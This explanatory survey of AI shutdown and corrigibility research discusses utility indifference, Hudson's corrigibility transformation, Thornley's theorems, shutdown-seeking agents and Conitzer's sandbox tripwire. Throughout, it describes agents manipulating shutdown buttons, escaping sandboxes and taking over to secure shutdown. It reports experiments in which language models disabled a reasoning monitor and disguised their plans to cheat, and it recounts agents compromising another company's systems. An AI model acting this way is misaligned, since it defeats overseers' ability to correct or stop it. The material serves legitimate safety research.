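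They therefore replace the fixed payment with a correction term, using a variation on Armstrong's technique. If the programmers press the button, the agent receives U_S plus an amount f that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, after a] − E[U_S | press, after a]

The first part compensates the agent for what it would have expected to achieve without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to get from U_S. If the agent expects 10 from its task and 1 from shutdown, f is 9, and a press leaves it with 1 + 9 = 10. If a lottery win raises what it expects from the task to 1,000, f rises to 999.

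Soares and colleagues prove several things about an agent with this combined utility:

- After a press, it acts exactly as an agent with the shutdown utility would. The correction is the same whatever final action it picks, so it doesn't change which action is best.
- Before a press, its expected utility is the same with or without one. If one action has a higher expected U_N than another, given no press, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the chance of a press.
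- It chooses its first action exactly as a task-maximising agent would if that agent believed nobody would ever press the button.

The agent shuts down when told to and otherwise works at its task, and it won't give up any task value just to change the chance that the button is pressed. This seems to be what the designer wanted, but the same property causes the defects. The agent plans as if nobody will press the button, so it doesn't prepare for a press.

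### What the balance leaves exposed

In the earlier building site example, suppose control software that obeys the shutdown command gives the agent a task value of 10 and a shutdown utility of 0. Software that ignores the command is slightly quicker to write, so its task value is 10.01, but its shutdown utility is −1,000 if somebody presses the button. The correction is 10 for the obedient software and 1,010.01 for the disobedient software. After a press, the agent ends up with 10 if it wrote the obedient software and 10.01 if it wrote the disobedient software, so it writes the disobedient software.

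Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the gain or how large the harm under U_S. The correction offsets the loss from damage to the agent's ability to shut down. For the same reason, the agent wouldn't use any resources to repair a broken button, although Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair safety measures or at least report the damage. Carey and Everitt's model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and an indifferent agent could make the right decision and still leave machines running.

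The agent can also increase its expected reward by choosing when the button gets pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The correction term gives the agent what it would expect if the button stayed unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so this expectation is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

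They compare this to "managing the news", a standard criticism of decision theories that let an agent choose an action because it would be evidence of a good outcome. The same incentive could lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down after every result but the best. The agent would also remove an arm that pressed the button when a coin landed heads, or try to change programmers who would shut it down after what it considers good news. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do damage after disappointing results so that someone would press it.

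Soares and colleagues think counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. The agent would calculate what would have happened without a press, instead of treating the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. They are less hopeful about fixing the problem with successors, because compensation for lost utility is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids that problem, but they say it still leads agents to act as if they held false beliefs and to accept bad gambles.

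Even a perfect balance needs a definition of shutdown. A program that runs on one computer can save its state and turn off the power. But if an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking everything down first could keep parts of the agent running for days. In their proofs, Soares and colleagues assume that somebody has already written U_S, which they call unrealistic.

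### Paying the agent to accept updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* also compensates the agent for what it would lose, but calculates the payment differently. It covers any update to the agent's goal and treats shutdown as one kind of update. The designer first gives the agent a way to refuse updates at no cost, so that each action comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. The payment then works as follows:

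1. For each action, the agent predicts how much total reward it would get under its original goal if it took that action while refusing updates.
2. It receives that predicted amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses updates.
3. It receives a small extra bonus, δ, if it chose the version that accepts them.

The new goal is myopic, meaning that the agent cares only about the reward for its current choice, so it has nothing to gain later by keeping that goal. The agent still takes the long term into account in its task, because the prediction covers the long-term results of each action.

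Hudson illustrates this with an agent on a grid that must reach a target. On the way, it has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but it can first detour to a button that disables such requests. The values below, which use a bonus of 0.1, are invented but follow his ranking of the actions.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Payment under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
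| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

Under the original goal, banning refusals would leave the agent to choose between 9 and 5, so it would make the detour. Rewarding shutdown would make it circle back over the tile to trigger a request. Under the new goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if a request comes.

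The bonus can be very small because the agent gets it for being willing to accept an update, even if nobody sends one. The agent gets a fixed reward for being off only when it is off, so a large one makes shutdown attractive. The calculation also removes the agent's gain from building the mechanical arm. An agent that refused the shutdown would still face a coin that lands tails half the time, so the amount it receives for building the arm is based on 5, minus the cost of the arm.

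Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible in the sense that the best actions stay the same if somebody guarantees that the agent's goal will survive updates sent through designated channels. The proof covers every original goal that places no value on the agent's goal for its own sake. It also requires that the rest of the world respond to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. Under these conditions, the agent scores as well under the original goal, up to the first update request, as it would have without the transformation. No other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standards when updates leave the goal in place.

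The agent also has no incentive to resist an interruption halfway through an action, since it has already received the reward for choosing it. Hudson shows that giving the reward this early is hard to avoid. If every action has an alternative with nearly the same results but a higher chance of an update, only a goal that rewards the choice itself, and not its outcome, can make the agent indifferent to interruption. He also proves that the transformation gives the agent no incentive to tamper with its own goal, even if it has learned a certain kind of wrong goal in training.

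An extension deals with successors by penalising any action that creates an agent without the same property. The penalty is larger than the range of values the original goal can assign, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. This answers the objection about the construction software, but only if the designer has a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work but suggests that the list could for now cover actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

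In a grid experiment on shutdown, agents trained with the transformation usually did what he intended. Agents with ordinary training, with small or large rewards for updates, or with hard-coded acceptance almost never did. In another experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. A large reward for updates worked about as well as the transformation overall, but agents with that reward often walked past ripe fruit to reach supervised fruit and get updated.

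Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests. He told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When he told them they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. When he described their goal as the transformed one, they disabled it in only 1% of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about nine tasks in ten, as the theory predicts, because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction but not its original goal. However, the models were given the goal in a prompt, so the evidence is weaker than if they had learned it in training.

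The transformation depends on the agent's ability to predict what would happen if it refused. It also doesn't discourage ways of blocking updates that have no downside for the agent, so engineers have to make sure that disrupting the update channel always has some downside for it. Hudson adds that an agent could block an update as a side effect of something else, or do serious damage before anybody asks it to stop.

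### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues' results concern agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents and help explain why the right reward is hard to find.

The First Theorem is the result described earlier: an agent that cares whether somebody presses the button will try to prevent the press or to cause it, depending on which outcome it prefers. The theorem assumes that the agent's choice affects only the chance of a press. Thorstad lists six conditions on the agent:

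- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- Moving probability between prospects that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
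- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

The robot that is certain U is 10 fits this description. Suppose it thinks the person will press with probability 0.1 if it waits. With b = 8, bypassing her is worth 10, waiting 9.8 and switching itself off 8. With b = 12, they are worth 10, 10.2 and 12. Waiting comes second both times because its value is a weighted average of the other two.

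The Second Theorem explains why b = 10 is fragile. It assumes the first two conditions on the list and completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent has no preference between two prospects, making either one even slightly better or worse gives it a preference. At b = 10, the robot bypasses the person if the plan's value rises to 10.01 and switches itself off if the value falls to 9.99.

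Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short or a long life and find between 0 and 5 facts in either. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so it prefers one life to the other in at least 30. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will therefore usually have a preference about when it shuts down.

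The Third Theorem addresses whether an agent would leave the button alone because interfering with it requires too great a sacrifice. It keeps the Second Theorem's conditions and also assumes that a number can express how well the agent does at each step, and that the agent is patient enough to sometimes give up a smaller amount now for a larger amount later. Such an agent will sometimes accept a loss at an early step to prevent or cause a shutdown at a later one, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. For example, if the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. Making agents less patient would reduce this willingness but also make them less useful.

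### Ways around the theorems

The uncertain robot with b = 8 waits, which doesn't contradict the First Theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent's choice changes only the chance of a press, but in the off-switch game the choice also changes the plan's expected value if the robot stays on. That value is 9.4 if the robot bypasses the person and about 9.9 if it waits and she lets it proceed, because she has filtered out some of the worse cases.

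Thorstad's point that a request to stop is evidence of danger also applies here, but how much that evidence helps depends on what the agent already considers possible. When the person presses, the robot in the example lowers its estimate of U from 9.4 to 7.2. That is still far above 0, so without a reward it would rather continue. If it had also given a probability of 0.002 to the plan being worth −1,000, and was sure she would press in that case, its estimate would fall to about −4.6 and it would accept shutdown without a reward.

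Other designs give up one of the conditions on the agent. Thornley says that Armstrong's indifferent agents violate the first condition on the list. Such an agent is indifferent between shutting down and carrying out a plan worth 10 if those are its only options. If it also has a plan worth 20, the reward for shutdown rises to 20, and the agent prefers shutdown to the plan worth 10.

Thornley himself proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which prefer some lives to others of the same length but have no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. They therefore have no reason to give anything up for a longer or shorter life. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button gave them more time. The agents chose the length of their lives at random and did nearly as well as possible for each length.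 Thorstad objects that such an agent keeps choosing at random however many extra coins a longer life would let it collect. Hudson adds that it can treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

Another option is to make the agent dislike interfering with the button, which violates the last condition on the list. Thorstad thinks an agent that respects people's wishes would naturally have this dislike once somebody has asked it to stop. Thornley doubts that training could make the dislike general enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, mislead people or build a decoy button.

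He also worries that the dislike could be too weak. It might hold throughout training and then give way when the agent finds an opportunity far better than any it has seen. A fixed reward has the same weakness, because a large enough plan value can always exceed b. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by giving the shutdown command strict priority instead of a finite reward.

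## What happens if being shut down is the agent's only goal?

If an agent gets a fixed reward for being off, a valuable enough task will outweigh that reward. This can't happen if being off is the agent's only goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed how such a goal can arise in AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise its total reward. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No real computer could run it, but researchers use it as a model of general intelligence.

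### Death as missing probability

AIXI interacts with the world in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. This happens because some of the programs it considers may never produce another output, and no algorithm can weed them all out. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

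P(death at this step) = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

If the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts add up to 0.9, it assigns the remaining 10% to dying. This counts as death because an agent that receives no further percept can take no further action. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state where its reward is always 0.

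Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on whether its other rewards are above or below 0. Suppose an agent has two steps left, earns 0.8 for each step of work and can end its life at the start of either step. The designer then subtracts 1 from every reward, so that a step of work pays −0.2:

| Plan | Work pays 0.8, death pays 0 | Work pays −0.2, death pays 0 | Work pays −0.2, death pays −1 per step |
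|---|---|---|---|
| Work for both steps | 1.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Work for one step, then die | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices. Here it reverses them, because death still has a value of 0. If the designer lowers the value of death too, as in the last column, the agent goes back to preferring work.

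Martin and colleagues prove the two results for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it, as long as some other action is worth more than 0. If rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action whenever it has one.

The sign of the rewards also affects how the agent treats a risk of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it collects the reward. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards, the values become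 −2 and −1/3, and the agent chooses the risky action.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability has to mean death. They think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. One way to handle ignorance is to assume the worst future that the model allows. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that future gives a reward of 0 forever, the same as death. If they run from −1 to 0, it gives −1 at every step, as in the last column of the table, and the agent does not seek death. A designer who wants a shutdown-seeking agent can avoid this dispute by adding an explicit off state with a reward of 0.

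### Why survival makes the agent more confident

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent is in a world that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step, but it starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe world. If it survives ten steps, it lowers its probability of being in the dangerous world from 50% to about 26%. If it survives fifty, that probability falls to about 0.5%, although the next step is still as likely to kill it as the first was.

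Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the next step approaches zero over time, whatever the true risk. The result applies only to the actions AIXI takes. An agent that always keeps away from a cliff gets no evidence about what would happen if it jumped, so it can go on believing that the fall would kill it.

By the same reasoning, an agent that wants to be off will treat every failed attempt to shut down as evidence that the method doesn't work. If its off switch is jammed, it will soon stop relying on the switch and look for another way. Some of those ways could be dangerous to people. Martin and colleagues warn that a death-seeking agent is a safety risk in itself, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

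### Shutdown in exchange for work

The obvious drawback is that the agent will shut itself down instead of doing anything useful, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out. Goldstein and Robinson deal with this by controlling the agent's access to shutdown. Their design has two parts:

1. The agent has one final goal, which is to be shut down.
2. Something in its environment or its own design keeps it from reaching that goal unaided. They call this an unfriendly environment.

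For example, the designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the agent can open on its own only by cracking cryptographic codes, and offer it access if it completes certain tasks. An agent that can't crack the codes has to do the tasks to get shut down. If it can crack them, it will open the safe and switch itself off, so the safe also works as a tripwire for hacking ability. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a separate forum proposal, keeps the assigned task as a secondary goal, but Goldstein and Robinson's agent does not value the task at all.

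Goldstein and Robinson call this approach "beneficial goal misalignment". Most attempts to choose a safe goal for an AI try to match it to what people want, which is hard to define and achieve. People don't want shutdown for its own sake, but it is much easier to define. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining it as using less than a set amount of computing power. It is also easy to achieve for an agent that can reach the shutdown button, so such an agent has no need to gather money or computing power first. People benefit from the work the agent must do before it can reach the button. The same goal would suit agents with very different jobs, since each user could control a shutdown command and set a different task.

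The agent could still learn a slightly different goal, such as pressing the button instead of being off. It might then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson mention a possible remedy, the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied, which give the agent a reason to be off that doesn't depend on a particular button.

Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft of the paper on the forum LessWrong in 2023, and one reader objected that the assigned work brings back most of the usual alignment problems. If people promise to shut the agent down once it has made a thousand paperclips, it needs to make them and can do so in harmful ways. The reader thought the real advantage was that the agent would use dangerous new abilities to shut itself down. Another reader saw this as a drawback for capable systems, because a system that can alter its own workings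 can also switch itself off, which would make it "a very expensive brick". In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable agent may shut down immediately. They take this as a sign that the designers need to build a better environment, and as a relief that the agent wanted nothing worse.

### The hedging that comes before the attempt

One of Goldstein and Robinson's safety arguments concerns entrenchment, in which an agent keeps adding safeguards after it has reached its goal. Suppose an agent wants at least a thousand paperclips, maximises expected utility and never completely rules out a mistake. After making a million paperclips, it is 99.999% sure that it has succeeded. It can still raise that figure by making more or by checking its count, and its goal gives it no reason to stop. Eventually it competes with people for resources. Changing the goal to exactly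 a thousand paperclips would remove the reason to make more, but the agent might still count them forever.

An agent that successfully shuts down can't do any of this. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent can't wrongly believe it has shut down. They draw on Descartes's argument that a thinking being can be certain it exists. If shutdown means that the agent no longer exists, then an agent that is still thinking knows it hasn't shut down.

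The argument holds only if the button works. Conitzer notes that if pressing it doesn't stop the agent, the agent may press it many times or acquire resources to make sure it has really been pressed. He suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. An agent whose goal was only to press the button might find a way to do so and keep running, while one whose goal was only to shut down might blow up the world.

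Even if the shutdown button works, the agent could do harm before pressing it. Conitzer worries that an agent might delay its shutdown while it changes the world to suit its plan, prepares backups or creates other powerful AI systems to make sure it succeeds in shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that tries to disempower humanity first because it believes it may get only one attempt at shutdown. They reply that people might stop the takeover and block the shutdown too, so the agent would have a better chance if it simply tried to shut down.

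The strength of this reply depends on how likely a takeover is to succeed compared with a direct attempt at shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that a direct attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and that failure is final. A successful takeover would make shutdown certain, but a failed one would lead people to keep the agent running permanently. The agent then prefers the direct attempt unless its takeover would succeed more than 90% of the time. The reply is therefore convincing for a weak agent, but less so for one that could probably take over. Better access to shutdown strengthens the reply, because if the direct attempt works 99.9% of the time, a takeover has to be at least that reliable to be worth trying.

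Goldstein and Robinson also suggest that people who notice a takeover attempt could let the agent shut down at once. This would limit the damage, but it would remove the agent's reason not to try. In the example, a takeover attempt that succeeds only half the time would now always lead to shutdown. The agent could also get itself shut down by making a credible threat, which is a form of the manipulation that Soares and colleagues warned about.

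The larger difficulty is that the agent is useful only before it shuts down, and the absence of entrenchment afterwards does not restrain it during that period. If people will let it shut down in return for a thousand paperclips, it has a reason to make extra ones in case they miscount, and to keep doing so until they let it shut down. Letting it shut down promptly would shorten this period, but the obstacles to shutdown that make the agent work also make it wait.

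### An agent that fears being restarted

Descartes' argument tells an agent whether it is running now, but not whether somebody will restart it later. How much this matters depends on what exactly the agent wants:

| The agent's goal | Its attitude to a restart | What it may do before shutting down |
|---|---|---|
| To be off once | Indifferent | Make sure that the attempt works |
| To be off for a while and then pursue another goal | Wants one | Protect itself from permanent shutdown |
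| To be off forever | Fears one | Stop people from restarting it |
| To shut down as many times as possible | Wants many | Take control of the on switch as well |

Goldstein and Robinson think an agent seeking temporary shutdown might set up cyber defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it is off. This is more likely if it has a second goal, such as making paperclips, that it can pursue once it is running again. An agent seeking permanent shutdown has no such reason to protect itself, so they think it may be less inclined to entrench itself.

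Several readers of the forum draft thought a goal of permanent shutdown could be worse. One argued that the agent would have an incentive to disempower humanity permanently before shutting down, since people might otherwise revive it. Another suggested it might start a nuclear war so that nobody was left to repair it or supply its power. Suppose an agent wants to be off forever and expects a 30% chance that people will restart it after an ordinary shutdown. It will then prefer any plan with more than a 70% chance of keeping it off permanently, even if failure means it has to keep running.

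People have good reasons to restart these systems. Goldstein and Robinson count it as an advantage that if an agent shuts down too early, its designers can fix the environment and try again with a new version. But if the agent regards the new version as itself, it has reason to prevent this. Conitzer has a separate worry that people might respond to each shutdown by restarting the system and making the next shutdown harder, which would defeat the purpose of the failsafe.

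An agent whose goal is to be off once doesn't care what happens to it afterwards, so this goal seems the safest of these. But one forum reader pointed out that people might switch the agent on again after it had achieved its goal, and it might then do anything. A designer could instead give each run the goal of ending that run. The agent would then have a reason to work each time people started it and no reason to prevent the next start, but only if it understood the boundary between runs as the designer intended.

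### What the agent counts as itself

The writer Gwern argued in the forum discussion that nobody can draw this boundary clearly for current AI systems. His example was AutoGPT, a program that pursues a goal by calling a language model many times. Shutting it down could mean ending one call, stopping every running copy or erasing the model from every computer that stores it. It is also unclear whether a compressed or retrained version is still the same agent.

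Goldstein replied that a generally intelligent agent would probably have some representation of itself, which designers could use to define shutdown. For language-model agents that keep a written record of their experience, shutdown could mean no longer adding to the record. Gwern objected that an agent could make its record read-only and keep acting from a copy in temporary memory.

The agent's view of its own identity can be dangerous in other ways. In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that believes it is identical to all its copies and similar versions. It might try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off. An agent that instead believes it ceases to exist whenever it changes could think it had achieved its goal while it was still running.

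Systems that the agent doesn't regard as itself are a problem too. An agent that has to make paperclips before it can shut down might build other agents to help. Goldstein and Robinson think it would make these helpers shutdown-seeking, because it would have the same difficulty controlling them that people have controlling AI, and shutdown is a safe goal for any task. Gwern asked why the agent would care what the helpers did once it was off.

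Another reader gave an example in which people promise to shut an agent down if it builds them an assistant for alignment research. The agent keeps the assistant under control instead of giving it a safe goal, because controlling it is easier. People check the assistant, find it useful and let the agent shut down. The assistant is then free to pursue a goal of its own. According to Goldstein and Robinson's argument, the agent has a reason to prevent trouble that would delay its shutdown, but this doesn't extend to trouble that starts afterwards.

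### Does the agent have to believe the promise?

This design keeps almost nothing from the approach based on uncertainty about goals. Unlike the agent in Russell's proposal, a shutdown-seeking agent already knows its goal, so it can learn from people's decisions only what they will accept in exchange for shutting it down. It never defers to their judgement, and if it can reach the shutdown button, it presses the button even if they would like it to finish the job.

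Making shutdown the agent's only goal protects people from some of the errors that can lead an uncertain agent to ignore a shutdown command. Carey's robot with the sign error ignored the command because it calculated that continuing would be better for the person. A shutdown-seeking agent could make the same mistake about her interests and still shut down, because its goal doesn't include them. But it also has no reason of its own to do the work well. If it finds a defect that the inspectors will probably miss, reporting it could only delay its shutdown. An agent trying to learn what people want would have a reason to report the defect.

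Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the agent might also try to stop people from removing its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They present the design as a route to safety that doesn't require an agent to be corrigible.

The agent works only because people have promised to shut it down afterward, so it has to expect them to keep that promise. Suppose it thinks it has a 90% chance of completing the task and a 95% chance that people will then keep their word. Working gives it a 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% chance of shutdown. If trying to break into the safe would give it a 20% chance, and a failed attempt would end the offer, it does the work. But if it learns that people kept earlier agents running after they had finished, it might put the chance that people will keep their word at only 20%. Working would then give it an 18% chance of shutdown, and it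 would try the safe.

The promise isn't enough if failed break-ins have no consequences. The agent would try to break into the safe first and do the work only if that failed, because this raises its chance of shutdown from 85.5% to 88.4%. Conitzer worries that an agent could spend all its time looking for ways to be shut down without working, but he thinks designers can set things up so that giving up the search and working soon becomes the better option.

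The agent has to believe the promise of shutdown, but the promise doesn't have to be true. People may be tempted to break it, because an agent that works well is the one they would least like to lose. But the agent will notice if they do, because it will still be running. A promise never to restart it is harder to trust, because the agent won't be running to see whether they keep it. If an agent wants permanent shutdown, people may therefore need to give it evidence before it starts work, perhaps by letting it verify that they have destroyed the means of restarting earlier agents. That would make the promise more believable, but they would have to give up a working system each time they kept it.

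## Can shutdown be the first goal and useful work the second?

An agent whose only goal is to be off does useful work because people have promised to switch it off afterwards. Conitzer proposes a design that doesn't need this promise. The agent's first goal is to shut down, and its second is to do useful work. Because it can't reach the off switch, it pursues the second goal.

Conitzer compares the first goal to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high. The developers expect the agent to fail at shutting itself down. If it succeeds, it is more capable than they thought, but it shuts down before using that capability for anything else. Developers could instead test an ordinary agent and switch it off if it proves too capable, but by then it might be able to prevent the shutdown.

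### A weak barrier inside a strong one

The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are computing environments with restricted access to everything outside. A simple, fast and reliable off switch lies between the inner and outer barriers. Designers make the inner barrier just strong enough that an agent able to get past it would worry them. They make the outer barrier as hard and slow to get past as they can. The agent does its work through a narrow channel, such as a text-only one. This channel limits how strong the outer barrier can be, because the agent might use it to persuade somebody to help it.

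For every capability the designers consider dangerous, a slightly lower level of the same capability should be enough to reach the switch. If an agent could manipulate its users but couldn't reach the switch, the inner barrier around the switch would be too strong. The designers tell the agent about the switch and make clear that getting past the outer barrier is not an acceptable way to shut down.

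This develops Goldstein and Robinson's idea of a locked safe that works as a tripwire. They consider the tripwire perhaps their approach's biggest advantage, because it could detect dangerous capabilities in a released system without constant monitoring. With an ordinary tripwire, people watch a system for dangerous plans or actions, but they may not know what to look for, and the system may hide the signs. Conitzer's agent aims to set off the tripwire, so it has no reason to hide from it. His outer barrier adds some protection in case the agent gets past the inner one and doesn't press the switch at once.

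### An uncertain agent that would rather be off

Conitzer recommends making the second goal as safe as other alignment methods allow and adding the shutdown goal as a failsafe. The second goal could be that of the robot in the off-switch game, which tries to maximise U, the plan's value to a person, without knowing what U is. Overconfidence about U can stop such a robot from deferring, but it doesn't weaken the shutdown goal.

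He doesn't work out how these goals would interact, but the off-switch game shows what to expect. Behind the inner barrier, the robot can't switch itself off, so it can only act at once or wait. The person can switch it off only if it waits. A robot that gives shutdown strict priority therefore waits whenever there is any chance that she will press the switch, even if it is certain that the plan is good. It would also wait for a coin toss that might switch it off, so its deference to her doesn't depend on trusting her judgement.

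The barrier also helps if shutdown has only a finite reward, b. The earlier analysis set an upper limit on b because a robot with a larger reward would switch itself off. If the robot can't reach the switch, that limit disappears, and any b above E[U | press] makes it wait.

Carey's robot with the sign error would now obey the shutdown command, because obeying would achieve its first goal. But if the robot can choose which plan to propose, it will choose the one most likely to get it shut down, even if that plan is harmful. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to the person, who stops it 5% of the time, and another is worth −10, and she stops it 90% of the time. The robot proposes the second plan, which gives her an average result of 0.1 × (−10) = −1. The first plan would have given her 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

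Designers can change this incentive by changing what her refusal does and which shutdowns count towards the first goal:

| What the person's refusal does | How the robot responds |
|---|---|
| Switches the robot off, which achieves its first goal | Looks for plans she will refuse |
| Switches the robot off, but only a shutdown it carries out itself counts | Avoids her refusal while it still hopes to reach the switch |
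| Cancels the plan and leaves the robot running | Lets its second goal decide |

The arrangement in the last row preserves the original form of deference. Her refusal doesn't affect the robot's chance of shutdown, so the robot waits if it is unsure about U and trusts her judgement. It fails to wait in the same cases as before. People still need a separate command that actually switches the robot off, and the robot must be unable to influence when they use it. If it could, then by Thornley's First Theorem it would try to cause them to use it.

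Once the robot can reach the switch, it no longer defers at all, just like an agent whose only goal is to be off. Benavoli and colleagues rule this out by requiring that an agent never cause its own shutdown unless someone has asked for it. Conitzer drops that requirement because the unrequested shutdown is the failsafe.

### The theorem about capabilities

Conitzer also asks what would have to be true for the design to guarantee safety. He describes an AI by its capabilities vector, a list of numbers with one score for each capability. He assumes that for every dangerous vector c, there is a vector a with a lower score on every capability, such that:

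1. An AI with capabilities a, or any higher ones, can get past the inner barrier.
2. Developers will at some point try an AI with capabilities b, between a and c, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
3. The AI with capabilities b will immediately get past the inner barrier and press the switch.
4. People will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The informal theorem is that, under these assumptions, nobody ever creates an AI with dangerous capabilities. For example, suppose there are only two scores, for hacking and persuasion, and that c is (8, 3), a is (5, 1) and b is (6, 2). The proof is by contradiction:

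- Suppose developers create an AI with scores (8, 3).
- They must already have finished evaluating one with scores (6, 2).
- That AI scored above (5, 1), so it could get past the inner barrier. It did so at once and pressed the switch.
- The developers then stopped creating stronger AI. An AI with scores (8, 3) is stronger, so they never created it, which contradicts the starting point.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Conitzer calls them rather strong and says he states them to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof.

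### Foreseeing the dangers in time

Designers have to anticipate every dangerous capability, because one they overlook may not let the agent reach the switch. In the example, a hacking skill of 5 must be enough even for an agent that is very poor at persuasion. Setting the barrier this low has a drawback when a dangerous capability is also useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also wants the model to help defenders find and fix such flaws. If this capability were enough to get past the barrier, the agent would shut down for the customers who needed it most.

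A capabilities vector also describes one AI at a time. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate during a test in July 2026. About 700 of them compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A group of agents may be able to do things that no member can do alone, so designers might have to set the barrier for the whole group.

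The attack also took place during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability. The theorem assumes that developers finish evaluating each AI before they try a stronger one, but testing in that order helps little if an AI does serious harm during its evaluation.

Some evidence suggests that capabilities don't jump too suddenly. OpenAI deployed its first model with what it calls High cybersecurity capability in February 2026, and by September it had judged that Astra met its Critical threshold. OpenAI released other models in between, so it had intermediate systems to evaluate. But this evidence covers one capability at one company over about seven months, and the theorem requires an intermediate step before every dangerous capability.

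### Whether the agent presses the switch at once

If an agent is sure it can reach the switch later, it can finish its work first and still achieve both goals. Suppose it values shutdown at 1,000 and each hour of work at 5, and expects a 0.1% chance per hour of losing access to the switch. Waiting an hour reduces the expected value of shutdown by about 1 but gains 5 from work, so the agent keeps working, even though it now has a capability that its designers consider dangerous. If each hour of delay also lowered the value of shutdown by 10, it would press the switch immediately.

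Conitzer wants the first goal to be shutting down quickly and gracefully, with little effect on the world. Designers would have to define "gracefully", and he suggests that research on limiting an AI's side effects could help. An agent might still delay shutting down if it had been trained or otherwise instructed to complete everything people asked.

Goldstein and Robinson name two dangers that the shutdown goal doesn't really address. One is the treacherous turn, in which a dangerous agent behaves well during tests so that people will release it. The other is an agent whose goals change after training, so that it no longer wants to shut down. Either agent could reach the switch and leave it alone, so developers who saw an untouched switch couldn't tell whether the agent was unable to press it or didn't want to.

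Agents might also delay their own shutdown to help one another. Suppose many similar agents are behind similar barriers. Each has a 30% chance of reaching the switch alone, but a 60% chance if the agents that get out first help the others before shutting themselves down. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action only by what it causes, so it has no reason to help, because helping another agent doesn't cause its own shutdown. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what an action is evidence of. If the agents reason alike, one agent's decision to help is evidence that the others would help it too. Functional decision theory can also lead agents to help, because it treats the decision as one made by every agent that reasons the same way.

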